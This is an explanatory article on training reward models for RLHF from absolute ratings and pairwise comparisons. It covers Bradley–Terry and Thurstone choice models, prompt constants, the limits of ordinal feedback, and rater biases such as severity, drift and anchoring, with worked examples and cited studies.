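# Combining absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons in one reward model

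## Reward models, ratings and comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Language model developers fit it to human judgements, then use it instead of human raters because a training run needs scores for far more answers than any team could read. Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

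The reward model usually starts out as a language model too. Inside a language model a text becomes a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and a final layer turns that list into a prediction of the next word. Engineers remove the final layer and put in a much simpler one, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write this as

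$$r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\phi$ the list of numbers and $\eta$ the weights. Training adjusts the weights, and normally the rest of the network as well, until the rewards agree with the human judgements as closely as they can. What "agree" means depends on the kind of judgement people gave.

### Three kinds of label

One example can illustrate all of them. Liu and colleagues take it from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer (A) to Flan-T5-XXL's (B).

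An absolute rating scores one answer by itself on a fixed scale. For example, a rater might give answer A 4 out of 5 and answer B 2 out of 5. The rater doesn't need to see the two answers together.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. The label contains only that choice, so it would be the same whether both answers were excellent or both were dreadful.

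A graded comparison records which of two responses is better and by how much, for example that A is "slightly better" or "much better" than B. The label scores the gap between the responses, so "much better" doesn't show whether A deserves a 5 or a 3. People confuse it with a rating because the form often has several points and the result looks like a score. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward models of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, used labels of this sort.

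Ratings are easy to convert into comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) took scientists' ratings of research hypotheses, five per scientist, and converted them into pairs to train a reward model. The original scores can't be recovered from such pairs, because ratings of 4 and 2, of 5 and 1, and of 2 and 1 all become "A is better".

Most reward models learn from comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a preference dataset may also hold scalar ratings, but that comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into existing models of choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that people often make comparisons more easily and reliably than they assign scores.

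### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. To train it on a comparison, one needs a rule that turns those two numbers into a chance that a rater prefers A. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the rule. It assigns every item a positive worth $\pi$, and makes the chance of choosing an item equal to its share of the total:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}.$$

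Rewards can be negative and worths cannot, so set $\pi=e^{r}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two rewards are equal. With rewards of 2 and 1 the worths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 out of 10.11 is 73%.

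Training picks the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. That means multiplying the probabilities of all the choices in the dataset, or, more conveniently, adding up their logarithms. Flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise, which for one pair is

$$L_{BT}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The rater picked A, so the loss is $-\log 0.731$, or 0.313. Had the rater picked B, it would be 1.313. The slope of the loss is $-0.269$ for A's reward and $+0.269$ for B's, so a training step pushes A's reward up and B's down equally. The size of the slope, 0.269, is the probability the model gave to B. Once A's reward is 3 above B's, the predicted chance of A is 95% and the size of the slope is only 0.047, so pairs that the model already gets right with confidence hardly affect it.

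The 73% could be the share of raters who would pick A, or the share of occasions on which one wavering rater would. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the first reading, in which each answer has a true quality, each rater adds a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution. They point out that the second reading leads to the same formula. Both readings are hard to check in reward modelling, because a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by the same formula, had more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models.

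A reward model can learn from single comparisons because the same weights score every answer in the data, so thousands of single votes constrain one another. If every answer had its own independent score, single comparisons would be useless. The loss on one vote for A over B keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the best fit would be an infinite gap.

The formula assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2.72 to 1 and B beats a third answer C at the same odds, then A must beat C at 7.39 to 1. Real preferences may not follow this rule. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, tested the assumption on 372 taste judgements of four versions of one food product and found no reason to doubt it. He reported that the model usually fitted well in his long experience with food and consumer testing, and that when it failed, one of the items often had some characteristic the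 others lacked. That exception may matter for reward models, because answers to a prompt differ in correctness, length, tone and much else, far more than four versions of one food product do.

Bradley came to the subject through tasting panels. His 1952 paper with Milton Terry included a small example where two judges compared roast pork from hogs on different diets. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same model for chess in the late 1920s, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. The model came into use for language models through human-feedback research, which Sun and colleagues trace to Christiano and colleagues (2017), Stiennon and colleagues (2020, on summaries) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022). Ouyang and colleagues produced InstructGPT, whose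 recipe Lambert treats as the canonical one.

### Thurstone's version

An older model starts from a different picture of the noise. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people comparing things like handwriting specimens. He supposed that a specimen does not look equally good every time one sees it. Its perceived quality fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal distribution, and the observer prefers whichever specimen happens to look better at that moment. His law relates the distance between two typical values to the share of judgements that favour the first:

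$$S_A-S_B=z\sqrt{d_A^2+d_B^2-2\rho\,d_A d_B}.$$

Here $z$ is the point on the standard normal curve below which that share of the area lies, $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the spreads of the two fluctuations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Thurstone listed five cases, each simpler than the one before. Case V, the simplest, takes all the spreads to be equal and the correlation to be zero. With the common spread as the unit, the square root becomes $\sqrt 2$ and the law becomes $S_A-S_B=1.4142\,z$. Read in the other direction, it predicts

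$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_A-S_B}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone himself recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

Put in values of 2 and 1 and the answer is 76%, against 73% from Bradley–Terry. Most of that difference is a matter of units, as with two thermometers marked in different degrees. Dividing the gap by about 1.7 instead of 1.414 brings the two curves almost on top of each other:

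| Gap in reward | Bradley–Terry | Normal curve, gap divided by 1.702 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Both curves are symmetric S-shapes that depend only on the gap, and it takes a great many judgements to tell 73.1% from 72.2%. Hamilton and colleagues write that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice, and Bradley compared the choice to that between the logit and probit curves in biological assays, where analysts have long used either. The difference matters more at large gaps. At a gap of 6, Bradley–Terry gives the rater about a 0.25% chance of picking the worse answer, more than ten times the chance under the normal curve. A careless click on an obvious pair therefore distorts the fit more under Thurstone's noise. Otherwise, Bradley–Terry is attractive mostly because it is convenient,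 since its probabilities have a simple formula and the normal curve's do not.

### The regression loss, and what happens when both rewards rise

For an absolute rating no choice model is necessary. If a rater gave an answer the score $s$, the usual loss is the squared difference between the reward and the score:

$$L_{reg}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2.$$

Minimizing squared error on ratings is also maximum likelihood estimation if a rating equals the answer's quality plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. Both losses can therefore be derived by assuming that each answer has a single unobserved number, its latent quality, which people report with error. The joint likelihoods discussed later build on this shared assumption.

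With ratings of 4 and 2 and rewards of 2 and 1, the regression loss over the pair is $(2-4)^2+(1-2)^2=5$. Now add the same number $c$ to both rewards. The comparison loss cannot change, because $(r_A+c)-(r_B+c)=r_A-r_B$. The regression loss does:

| Added to both rewards | Rewards of A and B | Bradley–Terry loss | Regression loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.313 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.313 | 0.5 |
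| 10 | 12 and 11 | 0.313 | 145 |

The best constant to add to the rewards is 1.5, the average amount by which they fell short of the ratings. An error of 0.5 remains because the gap is 2 points in the ratings but only 1 in the rewards, and adding a constant doesn't change the gap.

In Thurstone's model, as in Bradley–Terry, the origin of the scale is arbitrary. Thurstone noted this and said that any specimen could be assigned the value zero. Bradley and Terry made the worths sum to 1. Liu and colleagues point out that, for reward models, comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward. A different constant, the prompt constant, can be added to the rewards for each prompt. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the rewards of all answers about South African presidents and subtracting 10 from those of all answers about cookery would not contradict any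 comparison in the data. A trained network ends up with some value for each prompt constant, but the comparisons do not determine it.

Doubling both rewards, to 4 and 2, raises the predicted chance from 73% to 88%. So comparisons determine the scale of the rewards but not where zero is.

The word "absolute" causes some confusion in the literature. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model and describes the resulting scores as absolute quality assessments, suitable for thresholds and filters. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a reward model trained on comparisons does not measure absolutely and that its raw score should not be read as if it did. The first work is right that such a network can score an image without a second image to compare it with, but this does not give the score a zero point, as the second work correctly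 holds.

### Two units for one quality

Training one reward model on both ratings and comparisons is appealing because each has an advantage and some datasets already contain both. Ratings measure how good a response is in absolute terms, which comparisons don't, but comparisons are often more reliable. Combining them is difficult because they have different units and different errors, even though both are meant to measure the same quality.

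Ratings and comparisons use different units. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between two items means that the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time. On a rating form, a gap of 1 means one step, such as from "3" to "4", and the size of that step depends on the rater. The conversion between the two units may not be constant, or the same for all raters. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, warn that a rating scale can vary substantially between people, and within one person from day to day, even after careful training. They cite the LIVE collection of image-quality ratings, which came from seven sessions, each covering one type of distortion. Scores from different sessions were not on the same scale, so the LIVE researchers had to run eight more experiments to align them.

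Ratings and comparisons have different errors because people make the two kinds of judgement differently. Thurstone remarked that someone in a generous mood sees both handwriting specimens as a little better than usual. That mood raises both ratings but cancels in a comparison, just as the added constant does. He also noted that a comparison can exaggerate the gap between specimens, because an unusually fine one can make its neighbour look worse. Other errors affect both kinds of label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions raters who favour a longer answer because it seems more helpful. In the example, answer A is both the correct one and the longer one, so we can't tell from "A is better" or "4 out of 5" how much the rater was influenced by correctness and how much by length.

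Combining ratings and comparisons assumes that both reflect the same quality. This is a fairly good assumption in at least one field, image quality. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk report a study by Zerman and colleagues in which quality scores fitted from comparisons tracked direct ratings more closely than simple vote counts did. But the quality of an answer is broader than image quality, and it's less obvious that raters consider the same features when scoring one answer alone as when choosing between two.

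The units of a reward model's scores matter when a system must discard every answer below some fixed standard. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since its job is to find the good ones, so any stretching of the scale that preserves the order will do. Their argument does hold for choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, where ratings would help only as extra evidence about the order.

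## What ratings can tell that comparisons cannot

Comparisons are enough for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but other uses of a reward model need more. To find out what comparisons lack, we can ask what would still be unknown with an unlimited supply of them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinite data. In their framework, this ambiguity matters only for uses in which those reward functions lead to different decisions.

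### A graph in separate pieces

A dataset of comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that raters have compared. Lines normally connect only answers to the same prompt, so the graph splits into separate pieces, at least one per prompt.

Take four answers. A and B are the two about the South African president, and C and D answer a second prompt, about how long to boil an egg. Suppose that thousands of raters vote on each pair, 73% prefer A to B, and 88% prefer C to D. The Bradley–Terry model converts these shares into gaps of 1 and 2. All of the following rewards fit the votes perfectly:

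| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rewards 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Rewards 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

In the second row both egg answers rank above both president answers, and in the third row both rank below them. More votes on the same two pairs could not show which row is right. Each piece of the graph has its own prompt constant, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 constants unknown.

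A few ratings can join the pieces. Suppose that ratings contain no error, and that a rater gives A a 4, B a 3 and C a 3. The ratings of A and B show that one point on the form equals one unit of reward. The rating of C then fixes the level of the egg answers, and the comparisons place D, which nobody rated, two units lower, at 1. Only the first row fits these values. Real ratings contain errors, and raters differ in what they mean by a 3, so joining the pieces in practice takes many ratings and is only approximate.

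Comparisons across prompts can also put answers to different prompts on one scale. A developer can ask raters whether B is a better answer to its prompt than C is to its own. If they split evenly, B and C have the same reward, which rules out the second and third rows. One constant is still unknown, because rewards of 14, 13, 13 and 11 would fit too. That is a much smaller problem than 10,000 unknown constants, since the developer can read some answers at various rewards and decide where "good enough" begins.

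Cross-prompt comparisons may have a second advantage, which is that raters label them more accurately. Sun and colleagues derive this from two premises: raters err less when the gap in quality is wide, and two random answers usually differ more in quality when they respond to different prompts. In one of their worked cases, with normally distributed quality, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies within them, their formula gives 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

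They then trained reward models on either 40,000 same-prompt or 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons and used each model to pick the best of 500 answers. The cross-prompt models picked better answers. Their advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were close in quality, and it shrank when each pair contained the best and worst of ten answers. However, the "raters" in these experiments were other reward models. A reward model can always compare two scores, but a person may have no settled view on whether a good answer about presidents beats a fair one about eggs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that the method assumes people judge all answers by one reward function, and that even then, what a model learns from one prompt may not carry over to another.

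### When the prompt constant cancels

Developers usually train a language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem. The best policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for answers $y$ to each prompt $x$, is

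$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}},$$

where $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the starting model. Now add a prompt constant $c(x)$ to every reward:

$$\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}}=\frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\sum_{y'}\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}=\pi(y\mid x).$$

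The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Training changes the language model's answers but not the prompts it receives, so adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt does not change which answers the model learns to give. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the result to a wider family of penalties.

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the cancellation to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They rewrite the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term would take a lot of computation, but DPO doesn't need it because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

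Prompt constants cancel exactly for the best policy, but training only approaches that policy through random samples, where large constants add noise. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier researchers reduced this noise by shifting rewards to average zero for each prompt. Another remedy is to sample four answers to a prompt and subtract the average of the other three rewards from each one, which removes the constant.

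The constant does cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. A developer might score an answer with five models and keep the lowest score, in case one of them scores it too high. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the lowest score is meaningless if each model has its own prompt constants, since it may come from the model with the lowest constant. The paper proposes a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. Under this penalty A and B would get about 0.5 and −0.5, and C and D about 1 and −1. The reward models can then be combined, but C outranks A only because C beat D by more than A beat B. The penalty sets the constants by convention and adds no information about them.

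### When a cut-off needs it

Suppose a developer has answers to thousands of prompts and wants to train only on the good ones. With a cut-off of 5, the developer would keep both egg answers under the second set of rewards in the table and no answers under the third. The votes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the prompt constants.

A reward model can be excellent at ordering answers and still be useless for filtering them by a cut-off. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a model that led RewardBench in October 2024, scoring 94.1 out of 100. RewardBench tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The model's rewards for the answers in the test ranged from −33.50 to 2.654, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a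 reward is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. For filtering by a cut-off, they recommend a model trained by regression on ratings. Its outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, and the raters' instructions define 4 as perfectly helpful and 0 as not helpful.

The even odds at −15 are weak evidence by themselves, because "better of its pair" is a relative label and even a perfect absolute scale would have some level at which answers win half their contests. The way the model was made is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues started from a network that already predicted ratings from 0 to 4, trained it further on comparisons, and then extrapolated the change in its weights. The resulting model no longer had the meaningful scale, and nothing in a comparison loss would have preserved it.

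In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether scores are comparable across prompts. They collected 948 real chatbot conversations in which the user's next message showed either satisfaction or dissatisfaction with an answer, and measured how often a reward model scored a satisfying answer above an unsatisfying one, regardless of which prompts they answered. Their model, trained on four levels of satisfaction, clearly beat several Bradley–Terry models. But on RewardBench, which tests whether a model correctly ranks answers to the same prompt, the larger version of their model scored 86.0, while the best Bradley–Terry model scored 95.1.

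We would expect this pattern if absolute labels determine the prompt constants. But Peng and colleagues drew the training and test conversations from the same source and labelled both with the same language model, which gave their model an advantage. It would be fairer to test their model against a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons from the same conversations.

In *InfAlign* (2024), the relation between an answer's reward and its rank differed among ten prompts with 100 answers each. This is weaker evidence of arbitrary constants, because a perfect absolute scale could produce the same result if some prompts are easier to answer well than others.

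### A theorem about trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons are inadequate even for ordinary training, where the prompt constant cancels. They distinguish ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is better, from cardinal feedback, which also measures by how much. They prove that no training algorithm using only ordinal feedback can always select the model its developer would most prefer.

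The proof assumes that a developer has preferences between whole language models, as well as between answers, and that these preferences obey four standard axioms from economics (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). It follows that the developer values a model by adding up its expected rewards over all prompts.

The data consist of prompts, pairs of answers, and a label showing which answer in each pair is better. The labels are always correct and consistent, so labeling the same pair again would add no information.

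The algorithm must choose between two policies that differ on only two prompts. Policy 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and policy 2 gives the better-written answer to a trivial question. No available policy gives both answers.

Now imagine two possible developers. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about how much it matters:

| | Value of policy 1's lead on the medical prompt | Value of policy 2's lead on the trivial prompt | Preferred policy |
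|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 100 | 0.2 | Policy 1 |
| Developer Q | 0.2 | 100 | Policy 2 |

Both developers produce identical ordinal data, so the algorithm returns the same policy for both, and that policy is wrong for one of them. More comparisons can't help, because they would also be identical.

The proof is valid, but it covers a worst case and doesn't show how often real training goes wrong. If one policy could give the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers alone would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training involves trade-offs. In a DPO run, 27% of 100 held-out comparisons had a higher loss after training than before.

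What the algorithm lacks here is the relative size of the gaps, and the prompt constants play no part. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions express the same preference between policies exactly when one equals the other times a positive number, plus a prompt constant. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt but the multiplier may not. Different uses of a reward model therefore need different things from the data:

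| Use | Common level across prompts | Comparable gaps across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best answer to one prompt | No | No |
| Choosing a policy that must trade prompts off | No | Yes |
| Discarding answers below a cut-off | Yes | No |

Ratings could supply both, but gaps can also come from a graded comparison or a price.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five hired labellers to state the most they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse, though no money changed hands. For some pairs, the labellers used a reference improvement worth 1 in place of money. The dataset has more than 25,000 of these labels, which took about 6–10% longer to give than plain comparisons. The labels measure differences between answers, so they don't help determine the prompt constants. In a small separate check, labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

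The paper's most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on just three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which policy was better overall. In 90.3% of 401 cases, an algorithm using prices favoured the policy the labeller preferred, against 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two algorithms disagreed, the figures were 91.7% for the price-based algorithm and 33.3% for DPO (ties count for both). This is good evidence that prices carry information about trade-offs that simple wins lack, though it also shows that counting wins usually gives the right answer.

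The results from training a chatbot on the real prices are less certain. On held-out pairs, the price-trained model and DPO both ranked the preferred answer first about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Weighting the pairs by price gave 56.7% for the price-trained model and 52.8% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the price-trained model won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%. DPO did better where the answers differed mainly in style. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these figures, and the unweighted results changed greatly with $\beta$, from 65% against 50% at one setting to 34% for both at another.

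### Whether votes already measure strength

The theorem's proof assumes that the data contain no noise, but real raters waver and disagree. In the Bradley–Terry model, the share of votes then reveals the size of the gap, which is how 73% and 88% became gaps of 1 and 2. Developers P and Q would therefore produce different vote shares, and the proof would fail.

Whitfill and Slocum respond that most pairs in real datasets get a single vote, so we can't observe what share of raters prefers each response. But a network can pool single votes across pairs, and Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward gaps for pairs like those in its data.

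Whitfill and Slocum also note that the prices they collected don't follow the logistic distribution they think Bradley–Terry requires. But the model assumes logistic noise in each pair's gap, and their histogram pools thousands of pairs with different gaps, so it doesn't refute the model.

Their stronger objection is that vote shares don't measure how much a difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to advice they can see is dangerous. The vote shares are about equal, so the Bradley–Terry gaps are too, but the second difference matters far more.

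A reward model trained on comparisons can even reward the less important correction more. Suppose 99% of raters spot the spelling mistake but only 75% spot the medical one, because spotting it takes expertise. A model that fits these votes learns reward gaps of 4.6 and 1.1, so it rewards the spelling correction about four times as much. Vote shares measure a gap relative to raters' uncertainty, so they measure importance only if that uncertainty is the same for every prompt.

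Large reward gaps are hard to measure from votes. Vote shares of 99% and 99.9% correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, but they differ by only nine dissenters in a thousand. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves that if no set of rewards reproduces people's choices exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on which answers the developer happened to sample, so the same raters with the same opinions could yield different gaps.

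### Whether a 1-to-5 rating measures strength

Ratings may be as doubtful a measure of strength as votes. Whitfill and Slocum reject them, arguing that an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5. But their theorem doesn't require meaningful ratios. Trade-offs depend on differences between rewards, so it would be enough for every step on the rating scale to be worth the same. The difficulty is that the steps may be unequal. Going from 1 to 2 might mean removing a dangerous error, while going from 4 to 5 means tidying the layout.

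Unequal steps between ratings matter much less when the ratings are used as a cut-off. A developer who keeps answers rated 4 or higher only needs a 4 to be better than a 3 on every prompt, no matter by how much. Disagreement among raters about what earns a 4 is a more serious problem for this use.

The evidence on trade-offs is encouraging but limited. In Wang and colleagues' data, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with a separate label of how strongly raters preferred one to the other. But the raters scored both answers just before comparing them, and probably tried to be consistent. Each difference is also between two answers to the same prompt, so the correlation can't show whether two points on a medical question are worth the same as two points on a question about eggs.

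## How raters use scales: drift, anchoring and personal standards

Ratings can be compared across prompts only if a 3 means roughly the same thing from every rater on every day, and often it doesn't. In a 2026 study of aesthetic judgement, the annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

### A model of one rating

The usual starting point is to split a score into parts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a standard model of this kind. Leaving out the overall average, which they write separately, the score that rater $j$ gives answer $i$ is

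$$y_{ij}=q_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's latent quality and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The term $b_j$ is the rater's severity, a fixed amount they add to every score, negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. Suppose the two answers about the South African president have qualities of 4 and 2. Without noise, a rater with a severity of −1 gives them 3 and 1, and a rater with a severity of +1 gives them 5 and 3. The strict rater gives the good answer the same score, 3, that the lenient rater gives the bad one.

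Severity alone can't describe a rater who uses only the middle of the scale. That also requires a stretch factor, $a_j$, which multiplies quality. With a stretch of 0.5 and a severity of 1.5, the ratings become 3.5 and 2.5, and the gap between them is half the true gap.

Scale drift is a change over time in what a rater means by a given score, so it needs a term $d_j(t)$ that depends on the time $t$. Anchoring is the pull of an earlier item, score or example on the next rating. A simple version depends on how far the previous answer's quality was from the average. Together these terms give the rater's impression of an answer:

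$$z_{ijt}=a_jq_i+b_j+d_j(t)+c_j\,(q_{\rm prev}-\bar q)+\varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

If $c_j$ is positive, the score moves towards the level of the previous answer. If $c_j$ is negative, the score moves away from that level, so a fair answer gets a lower score after an excellent one, which psychologists call a contrast effect.

Most rating forms accept only whole numbers, so the rater also needs thresholds. On a 1-to-5 form, rater $j$ gives a 4 when the impression falls between the thresholds $\tau_{j3}$ and $\tau_{j4}$. Each rater has four thresholds, which can be unevenly spaced. One rater may give a 5 to anything without a mistake, while another almost never gives one. Changing a rater's severity has the same effect as shifting all four thresholds by the same amount, so an analyst who fits personal thresholds can leave severity out.

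Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assume only that each rater converts quality to scores by their own increasing function, so one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9.

### What cancels in a comparison

Severity, drift and the effect of the previous item cancel in a comparison for the same reason as the generous mood in Thurstone's example. Subtracting one impression from the other leaves

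$$z_A-z_B=a_j(q_A-q_B)+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B).$$

The thresholds don't matter either, because the rater no longer has to choose a category. The stretch still matters. A positive stretch can't reverse the true order, but a rater with a small stretch and the usual amount of noise will pick the worse response more often.

Comparisons also have errors of their own. Raters may favour whichever answer comes first or second, and the HelpSteer2-Preference labels show some position bias. Raters also sometimes click without reading. With logistic noise, both errors fit into the Bradley–Terry formula:

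$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\lambda_j}{2}+(1-\lambda_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(q_A-q_B)+p_j\big).$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the share of random clicks, and $p_j$ is the advantage of coming first, which changes sign when B comes first. If the true gap is 2 and the stretch is 1, an attentive, unbiased rater picks A 88% of the time. A position effect of 0.5 changes this to 92% when A comes first and 82% when B does. Showing each order half the time removes most of this bias, bringing the average to 87%. The effect of random clicks doesn't average out this way. If 10% of clicks are random and there is no position effect, A wins 84% of the time, and a plain Bradley–Terry model would estimate the gap as 1.7.

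Differences in criteria affect both absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons. A rater who values brevity and one who values detail are measuring different qualities, so they will disagree both when they score answers and when they compare them.

### How earlier answers change a score

In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) report a controlled experiment in which 240 crowd workers scored the same five items, with all 120 possible orders used across the group. Early scores bunched together and later ones spread out.

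This caution can be sensible, because a rater who has seen only one item doesn't know how it compares with the rest. Suppose the items arrive in random order and the rater wants to guess each one's final rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If an item ranks $r$th from the bottom among the $t$ items so far, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is $r/(t+1)$. The first item gets 0.5 however good it is. The best of five items gets 0.67 if it comes second and 0.83 if it comes last, while the worst gets 0.33 and 0.17 in those positions. Coming later therefore raises the scores of good items and lowers those of bad ones, which a single drift term can't represent. Wang and Pananjady's model lets the expected score depend on both the item's position and its rank among the items so far.

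Anchoring seems to pull ratings toward earlier ones in some cases and push them away in others. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) tested whether one label helped to predict the next in three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence of both positive and negative effects, so no single correction would suit every task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. This is a contrast effect, but one person's recollection is weak evidence of its size.

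Showing the answers in a different random order to each rater keeps the order from always favoring the same answer, but each individual score still contains an error from the order. Experience also helps. Wang and Pananjady give the example of graders for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, who grade essays full-time and gradually learn the range of essays. A crowd worker who rates only ten answers doesn't see enough of them to learn their range.

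### Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring

A rater's severity cancels in comparisons, so we might expect them to be more accurate than ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or to compare pairs. They turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. The figures below come from a longer version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

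| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% |

Comparing had a lower error than rating in six of the seven tasks and was faster in all of them. It may have been faster partly because workers made one choice per pair instead of entering two numbers. The advantage was largest for circles and piano notes, where people can see or hear a difference they can't easily put a number on. Judging the quality of an answer is more like judging taglines or search results, where the two methods were much closer. Those two tasks had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between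 workers.

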